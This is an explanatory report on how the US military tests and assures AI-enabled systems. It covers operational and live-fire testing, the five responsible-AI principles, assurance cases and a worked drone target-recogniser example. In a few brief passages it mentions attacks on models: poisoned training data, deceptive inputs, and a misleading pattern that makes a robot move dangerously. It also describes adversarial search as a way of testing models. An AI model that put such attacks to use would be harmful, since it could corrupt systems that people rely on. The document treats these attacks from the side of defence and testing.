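# AI assurance for military systems through testing and responsible-AI principles

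## Military testing and the five principles for AI

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system meets stated claims in its intended use, which covers the tasks, conditions and users for which someone has to judge it acceptable. Armed forces that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) can draw on a long practice of testing weapons and equipment before fielding them. Several have also adopted principles for the responsible use of AI. In 2020, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War in its own 2026 documents) committed to making its AI responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Since December 2024, its operational testers have had to evaluate AI-enabled systems against those five principles.

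An AI-enabled system is any system that operates wholly or partly by means of an AI model, including the hardware, other software and users around that model. Maven, a Pentagon project dating from 2017, is a well-known example. It finds and identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts can turn quickly to unusual activity. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

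### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

Test and evaluation means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists four purposes for it: describing performance, describing risk, informing the engineers, and informing the managers of the purchase. Both contractors and government teams run these tests. In the US Air Force, the Air Force Test Center runs many of them. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the center dates from 1951 and brought aircraft and missile testing under one organisation. A typical product of developmental testing is a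 performance envelope, which for an aircraft is the range of altitudes, speeds and weather in which it flies acceptably.

In operational testing, typical military users operate the system under realistic combat conditions, and evaluators judge whether it does its job in a mission. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) assigns this work mainly to operational test agencies. Each military department has its own agency, which is independent of the developers and reports directly to the chief of the service. The contractor's employees may take part only in jobs they would also hold once the system is in service, which prevents the developer's experts from helping the system pass its test.

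Operational evaluators start work well before a product is finished. For a major programme, they may first assess designs and existing data, then run trials of pre-production equipment. The decisive event is the initial operational test, which uses articles that represent the production version and must come before the decision to manufacture at full rate. Follow-on tests continue after fielding, whenever the system, the mission or the threat changes, and the instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of systems that are meant to evolve more dynamically, such as AI-enabled systems. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above the agencies, and the Director's office selects programmes for oversight and reports on them independently. Staff cuts have made the office smaller, and Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*,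 reported a watchdog's warning about them. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported the end of the office's public reports.

Live-fire testing exposes a system, in its combat configuration, to the threats it is likely to meet. Testers also fire weapons at realistic targets. The programme manager names the organisations that carry out the testing. They start with components, early enough for designers to correct weaknesses, and progress to the complete, combat-loaded system. Only the Secretary of Defense can waive the full-system test, and an alternative plan must then rely on tests of parts, accredited simulations and any available combat data. The threats now also include cyberattacks, lasers and high-power microwaves. For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds attacks on the model itself,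 such as corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

Evaluators use all this evidence to reach conclusions about four qualities that the instruction defines. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Because this definition concerns the unit rather than the device, an accurate target recogniser that overwhelms its operators with alerts could still score badly. Operational suitability is the degree to which forces can put a system in the field and keep it working there. It covers reliability, maintenance, transport, safety and training, among other things.

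Survivability is the degree to which a system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Evaluators consider how easily an enemy can find and hit the system, how much damage a hit does, how fast the system recovers and how many of its users become casualties. Lethality is the degree to which a weapon can destroy, disrupt or degrade its target's critical functions, and evaluators also consider collateral damage. The instruction requires a lethality evaluation only where it applies, so a tool that schedules aircraft maintenance does not need one.

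### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it suits its intended use. For example, a contract might call for a model that finds vehicles in daylight photographs with a stated accuracy. A model that reaches that accuracy passes verification, but it fails validation if the unit that receives it works mostly at night. Further checks against the contract would not reveal this problem.

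The official US definitions of verification and validation were first developed for simulations. Verification means checking that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications, and validation means checking that it matches the real world closely enough for its intended use. The Department of Defense's developmental guidebook extends both terms to a model's training data. Verification shows that the data are good enough to train a credible model, and validation shows that they can support a model suited to the mission and environment. An official may then accredit a simulation or dataset, certifying that it is acceptable for one specific purpose.

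Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the examples on which they check and tune a model during training. A developer who reports good validation results in this sense has not shown that the model suits any mission.

### Written rules and learned models

For decades most AI consisted of rules that programmers wrote by hand. Expert systems, which work through if-then statements to recommend a course of action, are one example, and conventional grammar checkers are another. The guidebook calls such programs procedural AI and advises testers to treat them as "just software". Testing software is hard, but the difficulties are familiar. A tester can read the rules, follow an input through them and find the line that went wrong. Working out how the whole system will behave from how a component behaves poses no special problem either, so standard methods apply.

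In machine learning, developers give a model many examples, correct it when its output is wrong, and repeat until it performs well. In supervised learning, the type the Pentagon's operational test manual concentrates on, every example is labelled with the right answer, such as a photograph marked "truck". Developers do not write the resulting procedure, which is stored in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model that recognises images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a large language model may have billions. Few of these numbers have a meaning that a person could check against a requirement.

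A tester cannot read a learned model's rules and, probably more seriously, cannot count on similar inputs giving similar outputs. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly over most of its flight envelope, and engineers know from physics where it will not, for example near the speed of sound. They also know from human-factors research that a two-way voice link becomes much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most learned models, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes occur, and they may be scattered through the middle of the range of use instead of at its edges. The Department of Defense warns that the usual test plan, which samples points and interpolates between them, tends to make a learned model look more predictable than it is and to miss the worst cases.

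Unlike a hand-written program, a learned model also depends on the examples used to train it. A model trained on desert imagery may fail in snow, with no faulty line of code to repair. Training also involves chance, so the same data can yield different models on different runs. The Department of Defense asks operational testers to allow for this variation in their planning.

The ethical principles apply to hand-written programs as well as learned models, though learned models raise a new testing problem. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that drafted the principles, counted both expert systems and machine learning as AI, and the guidebook also applies the principles to procedural AI.

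Autonomy is distinct from AI. A system is autonomous when people delegate a task to it and it can do that task without outside control. AI is one way to build such a system, but the two don't always occur together, since a vehicle might park itself using hand-written rules and a learned model might only sort photographs for an analyst who makes every decision. The Pentagon treats the two separately in its guidance and has published a guidebook specifically for autonomy, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

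### The five principles

The Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. They apply to combat and non-combat uses alike. The official wording, which the Department of Defense published in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, comes to this:

- Responsible: defence personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and they remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
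- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in its AI capabilities.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, of how developers built it and of how it operates. To that end its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation are transparent and auditable.
- Reliable: every AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses. The department tests and assures its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses, throughout its life cycle.
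- Governable: designers build AI capabilities to fulfil their intended functions and also to detect and avoid unintended consequences. A deployed system that shows unintended behaviour can be disengaged or switched off.

Of the five principles, only the fourth, reliability, mentions testing. It also describes a property of a system, which a tester can measure. Responsibility concerns people's conduct, and equity concerns the steps a department takes, so measuring a system provides less direct evidence about either.

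The Pentagon changed the wording of the principles before adopting them. *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board's October 2019 proposal, held people responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems. The Pentagon dropped "outcomes". The Board also wanted deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people, whereas the Pentagon promised to minimise unintended bias and did not mention harm. The adopted wording is broader because it also covers harmless bias, but softer because "minimise" allows some bias to remain. Under reliability, the Pentagon replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". Under governability, the Board had asked for human or automated shutdown of systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The adopted text keeps the shutdown but does not specify who or what should trigger it.

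These details matter when turning a principle into a test, because the principles contain no numbers. Two of them use the word "appropriate" without setting a standard for it, and "minimise" appears without a level at which the effort may stop. Later official paraphrases also sometimes change the meaning. In the glossary of its operational test manual, the Department of Defense defines equitable AI as fair and unbiased in its operation, which is a stricter condition than the principle the Secretary adopted.

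### The six tenets

On 26 May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued a memorandum on putting the principles into practice. It reaffirmed the five principles and added six "foundational tenets", and readers have confused the two lists ever since they appeared side by side. (The article in which MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, quoted the tenets in full also turned "equitable" into "ethical".)

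The tenets are areas of work for the institution. Governance covers structures and processes for oversight and accountability across the department and within its components. Warfighter trust covers education, training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback. The product and acquisition lifecycle tenet calls for tools, policies and guidance that apply responsible AI throughout a purchase. Requirements validation puts responsible AI into the formal statements of what a new system must do, so "validation" has a narrower meaning here than in testing. The ecosystem tenet covers cooperation with other agencies, universities, industry and allies, and the workforce tenet covers recruiting, training and keeping staff for this work.

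The principles and the tenets differ in what counts as a failure. If operators cannot switch off a drone that starts behaving strangely, the drone does not meet the governable principle. If the Pentagon has too few people who know how to test a drone, it has neglected the workforce tenet, however well any particular drone behaves. The lists connect at one point, the testing framework that the Department of Defense (2022) placed under the warfighter trust tenet in its plan for carrying out the memorandum. The department asked that the framework include guidance for turning the principles into "testable conjectures" for common technologies, missions and uses.

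### The documents in order

The Defense Innovation Board proposed the principles in October 2019, the Secretary of Defense adopted them in February 2020, and the Hicks memorandum followed in May 2021. The plan for carrying out the memorandum, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, was issued in June 2022. It divides the tenets into 64 lines of effort, by GAO's count, and assigns them to particular offices. The Pentagon released its Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023, and the operational test manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, refers testers to it for the specifics of each principle. The developmental testing guidebook for AI-enabled systems appeared on 27 February 2025, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. The companion volume on autonomous systems followed in September. In January 2026 the Secretary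 issued a new AI strategy that gives priority to speed. As of March 2026, according to GAO, the Pentagon planned to revise its test and evaluation policies for weapon systems by the end of the year.

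## Assurance as claims, evidence and argument

The Pentagon set out what it wants from its AI in the five principles, and assurance has to justify confidence that a particular system meets them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues chose the word "unacceptable" because no system is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. Kapusta works at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Jin at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on responsible AI.

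*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed work going back to 1985 and proposed a broader definition, in which assurance should also make a system's results ethical in context, fair to users and explainable to a layman. Under the narrower definition, ethical qualities count when they affect the intended outcomes or the risks.

A reconnaissance drone, for example, might use an aided target recogniser, a learned model that searches the drone's video for armoured vehicles and flags each possible one to an analyst on the ground, who looks at the image and accepts or rejects the flag. The drone is unarmed. It is intended for daylight reconnaissance from 500 to 1,500 metres over farmland, woods and villages, without snow on the ground, by units with trained analysts.

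Test and evaluation can show how many vehicles this recogniser missed in 50 flights and whether that number is acceptable. Assurance draws on these results and on audits of the training images, analyses of the design and surveys of the analysts.

Certification is narrower than assurance. A certificate records an official finding that a system meets one set of requirements, such as those for airworthiness or cybersecurity. The programme manager must obtain every certificate a system needs, but a drone could hold them all even if nobody has shown that its recogniser works. Separate approvals can also miss a danger that none of them covers. Kapusta and colleagues describe cyber testers who look only for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Neither group notices that an adversary could make the robot move dangerously by placing a misleading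 pattern in front of its camera.

Trust is an attitude that users have towards a system. An analyst may trust a poor recogniser because it performed well for a week, or ignore a good one after an embarrassing mistake. According to *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI wants systems that do what they should, don't do what they shouldn't, and have the trust of the people who use them in combat. Assurance can give users reasons to trust a system or to withhold trust.

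The fielding decision is also separate. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that this decision involves weighing the evaluators' judgement against operational need, cost and schedule, and that an authority outside the test organisation usually makes it. For example, a commander losing troops to ambushes may reasonably accept a recogniser that has little evidence behind it, and a well-assured recogniser may never enter service because it costs too much.

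### The three parts of an assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. The claims are statements that must be true for the system to be acceptable in its intended use. The evidence is what people have observed about the system. The argument is the reasoning for why observations made in one set of circumstances support a claim about the system in service.

Suppose the manufacturer promises that its recogniser finds nine in ten armoured vehicles, and the army copies the promise into the contract. Nobody has tested this by flying the drone over vehicles whose positions they already knew. The claim may well be true, but the army has no basis for believing it.

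Evidence gathered without claims is hard to interpret. A test team might fly for a month and report that the recogniser found 93% of vehicles at noon and 84% at dusk. The team cannot call either figure a pass or a failure if nobody has decided what the recogniser must achieve, or whether units will fly it at dusk. The team may also have measured the wrong thing, since the analysts' main difficulty could be false alarms. Richard and colleagues call such testing unfocused, and observe that the data may satisfy a required process without informing anyone's judgement.

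A missing argument is harder to spot, because the file looks complete. For example, the claim might be that the recogniser finds at least 90% of armoured vehicles in its intended use, and the test result might be 94%. But the testers flew over a desert range where the vehicles stood in the open, and the intended use includes woods, where crews hide vehicles under nets. The claim is clear and the measurement is accurate, but the result gives little reason to believe the claim. Richard and colleagues are most concerned about this failure, in which a system appears assured although nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claim.

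A sound argument has to justify four links between the test and the field:

- **The article tested.** Developers often compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, and the compressed version may make different mistakes from the one in the laboratory. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to consider this effect.
- **The conditions.** Weather, terrain and enemy behaviour in the test need to resemble those in the intended use.
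- **The sampled points.** Testers who flew at 500 and 1,500 metres need a reason to believe that nothing odd happens at 1,000. With a learned model, interpolation is a poor reason.
- **The measure.** A score on still images reveals little about whether an analyst watching live video gets a flag before the vehicle drives under a tree.

### How ethics entered the test manual

Two paragraphs of the Pentagon's operational test manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, tie the department's ethical principles to testing. One requires operational test agencies to use their findings on the principles in their conclusions about operational effectiveness and suitability, which also draw on system safety, security, interpretability and how people work with the machine. The other requires a programme's test strategy to "document and demonstrate alignment" with the principles in the context of the operational mission.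 The manual does not yet cover generative AI.

The same report can therefore count both a shortfall on a principle and a poor detection rate against a system. If analysts cannot tell when the recogniser is processing inputs it cannot handle reliably, evaluators might conclude that a unit equipped with it will do reconnaissance badly, which is a finding about effectiveness. Still, "inform" is a weak verb, and the Pentagon set neither a score below which a system fails on a principle nor a rule that failing on one principle means failing the evaluation.

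The Department of Defense gives developmental testers similar advice. Its guidebook for them includes adherence to responsible-AI policies among the areas to test while the design can still be changed cheaply.

The reasoning behind this approach predates the manual. In CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), officials argued that programmes should treat responsible AI like requirements for performance, reliability and safety. They expected testing to build only part of the case and warned that there would be no "magic" numbers to set requirements against. Programmes would have to combine several methods and sources of evidence in an assurance case.

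The manual assigns CDAO to issue guidance on defining testable requirements for the principles. Testers are supposed to find the specifics in the office's Responsible AI Toolkit, but the Department of Defense's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* describes the toolkit as voluntary, with no legal or policy authority of its own. Testers are therefore required to evaluate the principles but not to follow the toolkit's guidance on how to do so.

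### From principles to questions

The toolkit consists of a long series of questions and a list of more than 70 software tools and other resources that help answer them. Labels on each question show which team members should deal with it. CDAO arranged the questions under six activities, whose initials spell SHIELD: set foundations, hone operationalisations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring.

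A team starts by identifying the laws, policies and ethical commitments that apply to its project, and the harms the system might cause. It records these as "statements of concern", each a sentence or two long with an estimate of likelihood and impact. For the recogniser, one might read: "The model may mistake farm machinery for armoured vehicles, especially in districts with few training images." The team then decides how to measure each concern, tries to reduce it, and checks whether this worked.

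Many of the questions in the Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* prompt a team to define measurable criteria. They cover whether every requirement and concern has a benchmark of success and failure, whether missing an object is worse for the mission than raising a false alarm, how errors affect different sub-populations, and which definition of fairness suits the purpose. Other questions concern human approval of automated decisions and whether anyone can stop the system or return it to an earlier version. The team also has to consider whether some concepts cannot be measured at all. During testing, it must confirm that its chosen measures make sense for the use case and the principles.

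In the department's worked example for the governable principle, a project that detects and tracks objects can use tools for "competence estimation". These indicate how uncertain the model is about an answer or whether an input differs from its training data. They help with the part of the principle about detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. They provide no evidence that an operator can switch the system off, so this ability needs its own test.

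Some questions are "gates", which a team should address before it moves to the next stage. For some gates, the team has to set the performance measure and threshold itself, since its members know the application best. This makes the toolkit flexible enough for a logistics program or a drone, but it also lets people under pressure to finish decide what performance is good enough. The department planned to add a tool to establish who is accountable for setting and passing the gates.

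The toolkit's name has changed, but it still helps teams assess their alignment with the department's AI ethical principles. At one point its home page used the name Reliable Artificial Intelligence Toolkit, which kept the initials. By August 2026 CDAO was listing it as the AI Assurance Toolkit, with a description that omits the "ethical considerations" in an earlier listing. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left out the principles, as Defense One (2026) pointed out.

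### Prepare, establish, maintain

The toolkit helps a team find concerns and measures. The framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed in 2025 organises the answers into an assurance case. It starts from one top-level claim, their definition of assurance applied to a specific system. The developers break this claim into smaller ones, then go through three phases.

In the first phase, preparation, the developers describe the military need, the system and its scope, including foreseeable misuse. For example, a unit might fly the recogniser at night or treat its flags as confirmed targets. The developers also define the claims, choose the kinds of evidence that could support them, and decide how reviewers will examine and accept the case. Doing this before testing makes it harder for a team that set a requirement of 90% to decide afterwards that 84% is enough.

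In the second phase, the team establishes assurance through repeated assessment. In each round, it plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, improves the system and checks that the improvement worked. The team looks for hazards in early rounds and may validate performance in a realistic environment in later ones. It adds the evidence to the assurance case until the relevant stakeholders accept the top-level claim.

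Assurance can also lapse, so in the third phase the team maintains it after fielding by monitoring the system, collecting feedback from operators, controlling new versions and investigating incidents. The team reassesses the system at regular intervals and after major changes, and a bad finding can send it back to an earlier phase.

Kapusta and colleagues argue that this approach would make fielding faster as well as more careful. Safety, cyber, legal and performance offices now often ask for separate tests and slightly different reports on the same system. A single assurance case could reuse the documents that each office already needs. But the framework is a proposal, and its proponents acknowledge that it needs more detail to be used in practice. It does not prescribe levels of performance or risk, test methods or roles.

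Its definition of "assured" also has a weakness. A system is assured when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. Credulous or hurried stakeholders could therefore make a poor system "assured" by accepting a poor case, so the definition relies heavily on reviewers being able and willing to reject one.

### One claim for each principle

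The table gives one testable claim about the recogniser for each principle. The numbers are invented, and a real programme would have to agree on its own with its users, commanders and lawyers.

| Principle | Measure | Conditions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Share of armoured vehicles in view that the recogniser flags; false alarms per flight hour | The full range of the intended use, with test data withheld from the developer | At least 90% flagged, with 95% statistical confidence; at most two false alarms an hour |
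| Equitable | Share of civilian vehicles that the recogniser wrongly flags | Farm, goods and passenger vehicles in every district of the intended use | At most one percentage point between the highest and lowest rates |
| Traceable | Share of flags for which an outside auditor can recover the image, model version, training dataset and analyst's decision | A random sample of 200 flags from an exercise, using stored records alone | At least 99% |
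| Governable | Share of trials with a warning to the analyst within 10 seconds; share in which the analyst can switch the recogniser off within 5 seconds | Flights in snow and darkness and with simulated camera faults, all outside the intended use | Warning in at least 95% of trials; switch-off in every trial |
| Responsible | Share of false flags that analysts reject before reporting a vehicle | Trained analysts working full shifts at the expected rate of alerts in an operational test | At least 90% |

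The confidence requirement in the reliable claim means the test must be large enough that a recogniser whose true rate was below 90% would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck. The equitable claim focuses on civilian vehicles because their drivers would bear the consequences of a false flag, such as a patrol stopping them. The responsible claim is about the analysts as much as the software, so a laboratory test of the model alone could not support it.

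Testers need to check all five claims on the same version of the recogniser with the same settings. If engineers make it more sensitive, it will find more armoured vehicles, which supports the claim that it is reliable. It will also raise more false alarms, so the analyst will have less time to check each one and may reject fewer of them. CDAO had this sort of problem in mind when it described the principles as interdependent in operation.

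### Are the principles too vague to test?

A sceptic could object that someone simply invented the precision in these claims. The equitable principle does not specify how low bias must be to count as minimised, so two competent testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a system met it. A programme team in a hurry could then choose the interpretation that its system already satisfies.

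Supporters of the principles have recognised the difficulty too. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called for explicit guidance to support testable metrics for the principles. He wanted policy offices to work with programme offices and engineers to translate ideas like "equitability" into performance parameters that testers can assess. He expected the procedures to be highly specific to the type of system, and suggested that testers share case studies to build the kind of knowledge they already have about crewed aircraft.

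Emelia Probasco found a related problem in a 2022 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. She mapped the five principles onto draft definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon's "reliable" combines safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers have to verify separately. It also leaves out consistent performance over time, which is what engineers ordinarily mean by reliability. Her example is a model that must correctly recognise mobile missile carriers 99.99% of the time. If the rate later falls to 98%, the model has become unreliable in NIST's sense and may be mistaking some missile carriers for vehicles such as passenger buses.

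Probasco recommended that the Pentagon change much of its vocabulary, replacing "reliable" with "reliability", "governable" with "safe", and "equitable" with "managing bias". She also recommended adding accuracy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability and privacy. She wanted to keep "responsible" and "traceable" because they express duties particular to the armed forces.

Better terms would help, but even a vague principle can yield testable claims. "Suitability" is vague too, and operational testers have long broken it down into measures such as hours between failures and time to repair. Probasco credits NIST with asking whether an AI system is trustworthy enough in a given situation, with given precautions, instead of whether it is trustworthy. The table takes the same approach. A test team can find out whether this recogniser wrongly flags tractors more often in one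 district than in another, even though nobody can test whether AI is equitable in general.

So the vagueness objection holds against a universal test of a principle but is much weaker against a claim tied to an intended use. Even a precise claim can be hard to test. Johnson lists immature testing methods and gaps in the assurance workforce among the conditions the Pentagon faces, and clearer definitions would not remove either.

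One drawback of the translation is that a claim covers less than its principle. An auditor could recover the records for every flag even if the analysts had no idea how the recogniser worked, but their understanding is half of what the traceable principle is about. A recogniser that wrongly flagged a tenth of civilian vehicles everywhere would satisfy the equitable claim and fail only the limit on false alarms in the reliable claim. NIST's draft similarly says that systems with mitigated biases are not necessarily fair.

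Another problem is that a moral choice starts to look like a technical one. Allowing a gap of one percentage point means deciding how unevenly the system's mistakes may fall on civilians. Testers can measure the gap, but they have no special authority to say how large it may be. Once the number is in a test plan, people may stop asking who chose it and why. Probasco warns that even the best definitions cannot prevent a disaster if people treat requirements and risk management as box-checking.

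Testing covers the responsible principle least well, because the principle concerns judgement in situations that a test plan may not include. Probasco describes a commander who deploys an autonomous vehicle where its mere presence could escalate a conflict. Even if the vehicle took no aggressive action and had passed every test, the commander would still be responsible for the decision to send it.

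## Reliable: performance within a defined use

The reliable principle calls for testing safety, security and effectiveness within explicit, well-defined uses, so the results support claims only about the use that the testers reproduced. The recogniser on the reconnaissance drone, for example, is not meant for snow. Missing a vehicle in a snowfield would not count against the claim that it is reliable, but a unit that flew the drone over snow would have no evidence that the recogniser works there.

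Safety depends on how much harm a mistake causes, which in turn depends on everything connected to the component that made it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile in 2003 and shot it down, killing both crew members. A Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the battery classified targets, its rules for firing and its autonomous operation. A test of the classification alone would have missed problems with the firing rules and autonomous operation.

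Engineers usually use "reliability" in a narrower sense. If a fleet of radios works for 10,000 hours and breaks down 20 times, the mean time between failures is 500 hours, and an army can plan repairs and spare parts around that figure. The drone's engine and camera need such figures too. But the Department of Defense points out in its guidebook for developmental testers that software does not wear out, and a learned model's errors are unpredictable in timing and size. The recogniser fails because of what is in front of the camera. It might find every vehicle during 100 hours over farmland and then miss all of them in the first wood, and an average over the whole period would not describe its performance in either place. The department therefore calls for new measures of reliability, and for programmes to keep the full history of a system's performance.

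The glossary of the Department of Defense's operational test manual adds to the wording that the Secretary adopted. Under the glossary's definition, reliable AI also generates consistent and accurate outputs, withstands errors and recovers quickly from interruptions. This partly answers Probasco's complaint that the principle leaves out consistent performance.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

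An object in the drone's video either is or is not an armoured vehicle, and the recogniser either flags it or does not. The usual scores are ratios between the four possible outcomes:

- Accuracy is the percentage of all answers that are correct.
- Precision is the percentage of flags that are correct.
- Recall is the percentage of real armoured vehicles that the recogniser flags. Testers also call it the probability of detection.
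- The false-alarm rate is the percentage of other objects that the recogniser wrongly flags.

Suppose the recogniser has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that one object in every 1,000 is an armoured vehicle. After 100,000 objects, the results would look like this:

| | Armoured vehicle | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, so the precision is 8.7%. The recogniser is rarely wrong about any one tractor, shed or haystack, but these objects are so common that the few mistakes about them swamp the correct flags. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of all objects that are targets, then:

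precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*))

Accuracy hides the problem, because this recogniser is 99.0% accurate while a broken one that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. The developmental guidebook gives a similar example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

Precision can also mislead when the test images contain the wrong mix of objects. Developers often include many more targets than a drone would meet, because they need enough to measure recall. In a test on 500 armoured vehicles and 500 other objects, the same recogniser would produce 475 correct flags and five false ones, a precision of 99%. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the proportion of targets. If a test report gives both, a commander can work out the precision for any base rate, provided that the vehicles and clutter in the test resemble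 those in the field.

The sample claim for the reliable principle allowed at most two false alarms per flight hour. If the camera passes over 1,000 objects an hour, that limit is a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. If only one of those objects is an armoured vehicle, the analyst would still see about two false flags for each correct one. This may be acceptable if the analyst can check each flag in a few seconds before anyone acts on it, but it would be unacceptable if each flag sent out a patrol.

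The recogniser gives each object a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it more sensitive but also causes more false alarms. Testers plot recall against the false-alarm rate at many thresholds to produce a receiver operating characteristic curve. Someone who knows the mission then has to choose a point on the curve. In a hypothetical case from the Department of Defense, a contract rewards the maker of a chemical-agent detector for a high probability of detection. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms for troops to use it.

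Combining precision and recall into one score does not remove the need to choose between them. The F1 score, a common summary, is their harmonic mean. A model with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 score of 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. A convoy worried about an ambush would probably prefer the second model, while an artillery unit short of shells might want the first. An overall score can also hide differences in performance between subgroups, such as vehicle types or districts, which matter for the equitable principle.

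### The four datasets

None of these scores means much if the developers have already trained the model on the test images. A large model can fit the peculiarities of its training examples, a fault that engineers call overfitting, and then do badly on new ones. In its operational test manual, the Department of Defense therefore distinguishes four datasets:

- Developers fit the model to the training dataset. Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance.
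- The validation dataset, on which developers tune the model during training, comes from the same population as the training data.
- The test dataset serves to assess the model once training is complete. It may also come from the same population, and developers and testers share it so that both evaluate the model consistently.
- The independent test dataset has no examples in common with the other three, and the testers do not share it with the developers. It has to represent military operations and include unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. It must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

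Developers can overfit to a shared test dataset without cheating. Suppose they build 20 versions of the recogniser, each with a true recall of 90%, and try them all on 200 armoured vehicles. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 94% by luck. Real versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the best version's score would still be too high on average. Its expected score on a fresh set of 200 vehicles would be 90%.

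The operational test agency and a "trusted agent", whom the programme manager helps to appoint, withhold the independent data. The Pentagon notes in its developmental guidebook that teams typically set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing, and it recommends that professional testers help divide the data.

Video is difficult to divide between training data and an independent dataset because neighbouring frames can show the same vehicle in the same light a fraction of a second apart. Putting one frame in each dataset would satisfy a rule against shared examples, since the images are different, but the datasets would not be truly independent. Testers can avoid this problem by assigning whole flights, or preferably whole locations, to one dataset or the other.

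An independent dataset also loses value with use. Each time testers tell a developer which images the system handled poorly, the next version can improve on those images without improving on others. The manual calls for the dataset to grow over time, which helps if the new images come from new places and conditions.

Both the training data and the independent test data may be partly synthetic. For example, they may include computer-generated pictures of a missile launcher in snow if nobody has photographed one there. The model may then learn from patterns that exist only in the synthetic pictures. The Department of Defense suggests comparing the main ways in which the real and synthetic data vary, and watching for a gap between the model's performance on the two. A test using only synthetic pictures could not reveal such a gap.

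### Average and worst-case performance

A test team cannot fly every combination of altitude, light, weather and terrain. In a designed experiment, the team selects combinations that separate the effect of each factor, then fits a statistical model to estimate performance between the tested points. For example, if the recogniser found 94% of vehicles from 500 metres and 92% from 1,500, the team might estimate 93% at 1,000. This estimate assumes that performance changes continuously and that the scatter in results at the tested points bounds the error between them.

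Learned models are prone to abrupt changes in performance, which engineers call brittleness, and these changes break both assumptions. At 1,000 metres, a vehicle might appear at a size that was rare in the training images, and recall could fall to 60%. Testers may not be able to repeat a failure, because they cannot recreate the exact pixels that caused it on a second flight.

For this reason, the guidebook calls for describing average and worst-case performance separately, and says the two will probably need different methods. Designed experiments are poor at finding narrow gaps in performance, but they remain useful for measuring the average, because a few such gaps have little effect on it if they are rare in the intended use.

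Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs needed to find combinations of conditions that cause failures. Six factors with four settings each give 4,096 combinations, but about 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings from different factors. Those runs would expose a recogniser that failed whenever low sun coincided with wet ground, even if it worked in each condition separately. They could easily miss a failure that also required a particular paint colour.

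Adversarial search uses the result of each test to choose the next. Testers might start with a simulated scene in which the recogniser detects a tank, then move the sun, turn the tank or add a tree, keeping whichever changes lower the recogniser's score. After thousands of automated steps, they may reach a scene where it no longer detects the tank. This finds failures much more efficiently than random sampling, but the share of failures in the search is not an estimate of the failure rate in service. The testers have to find out separately how often such scenes occur.

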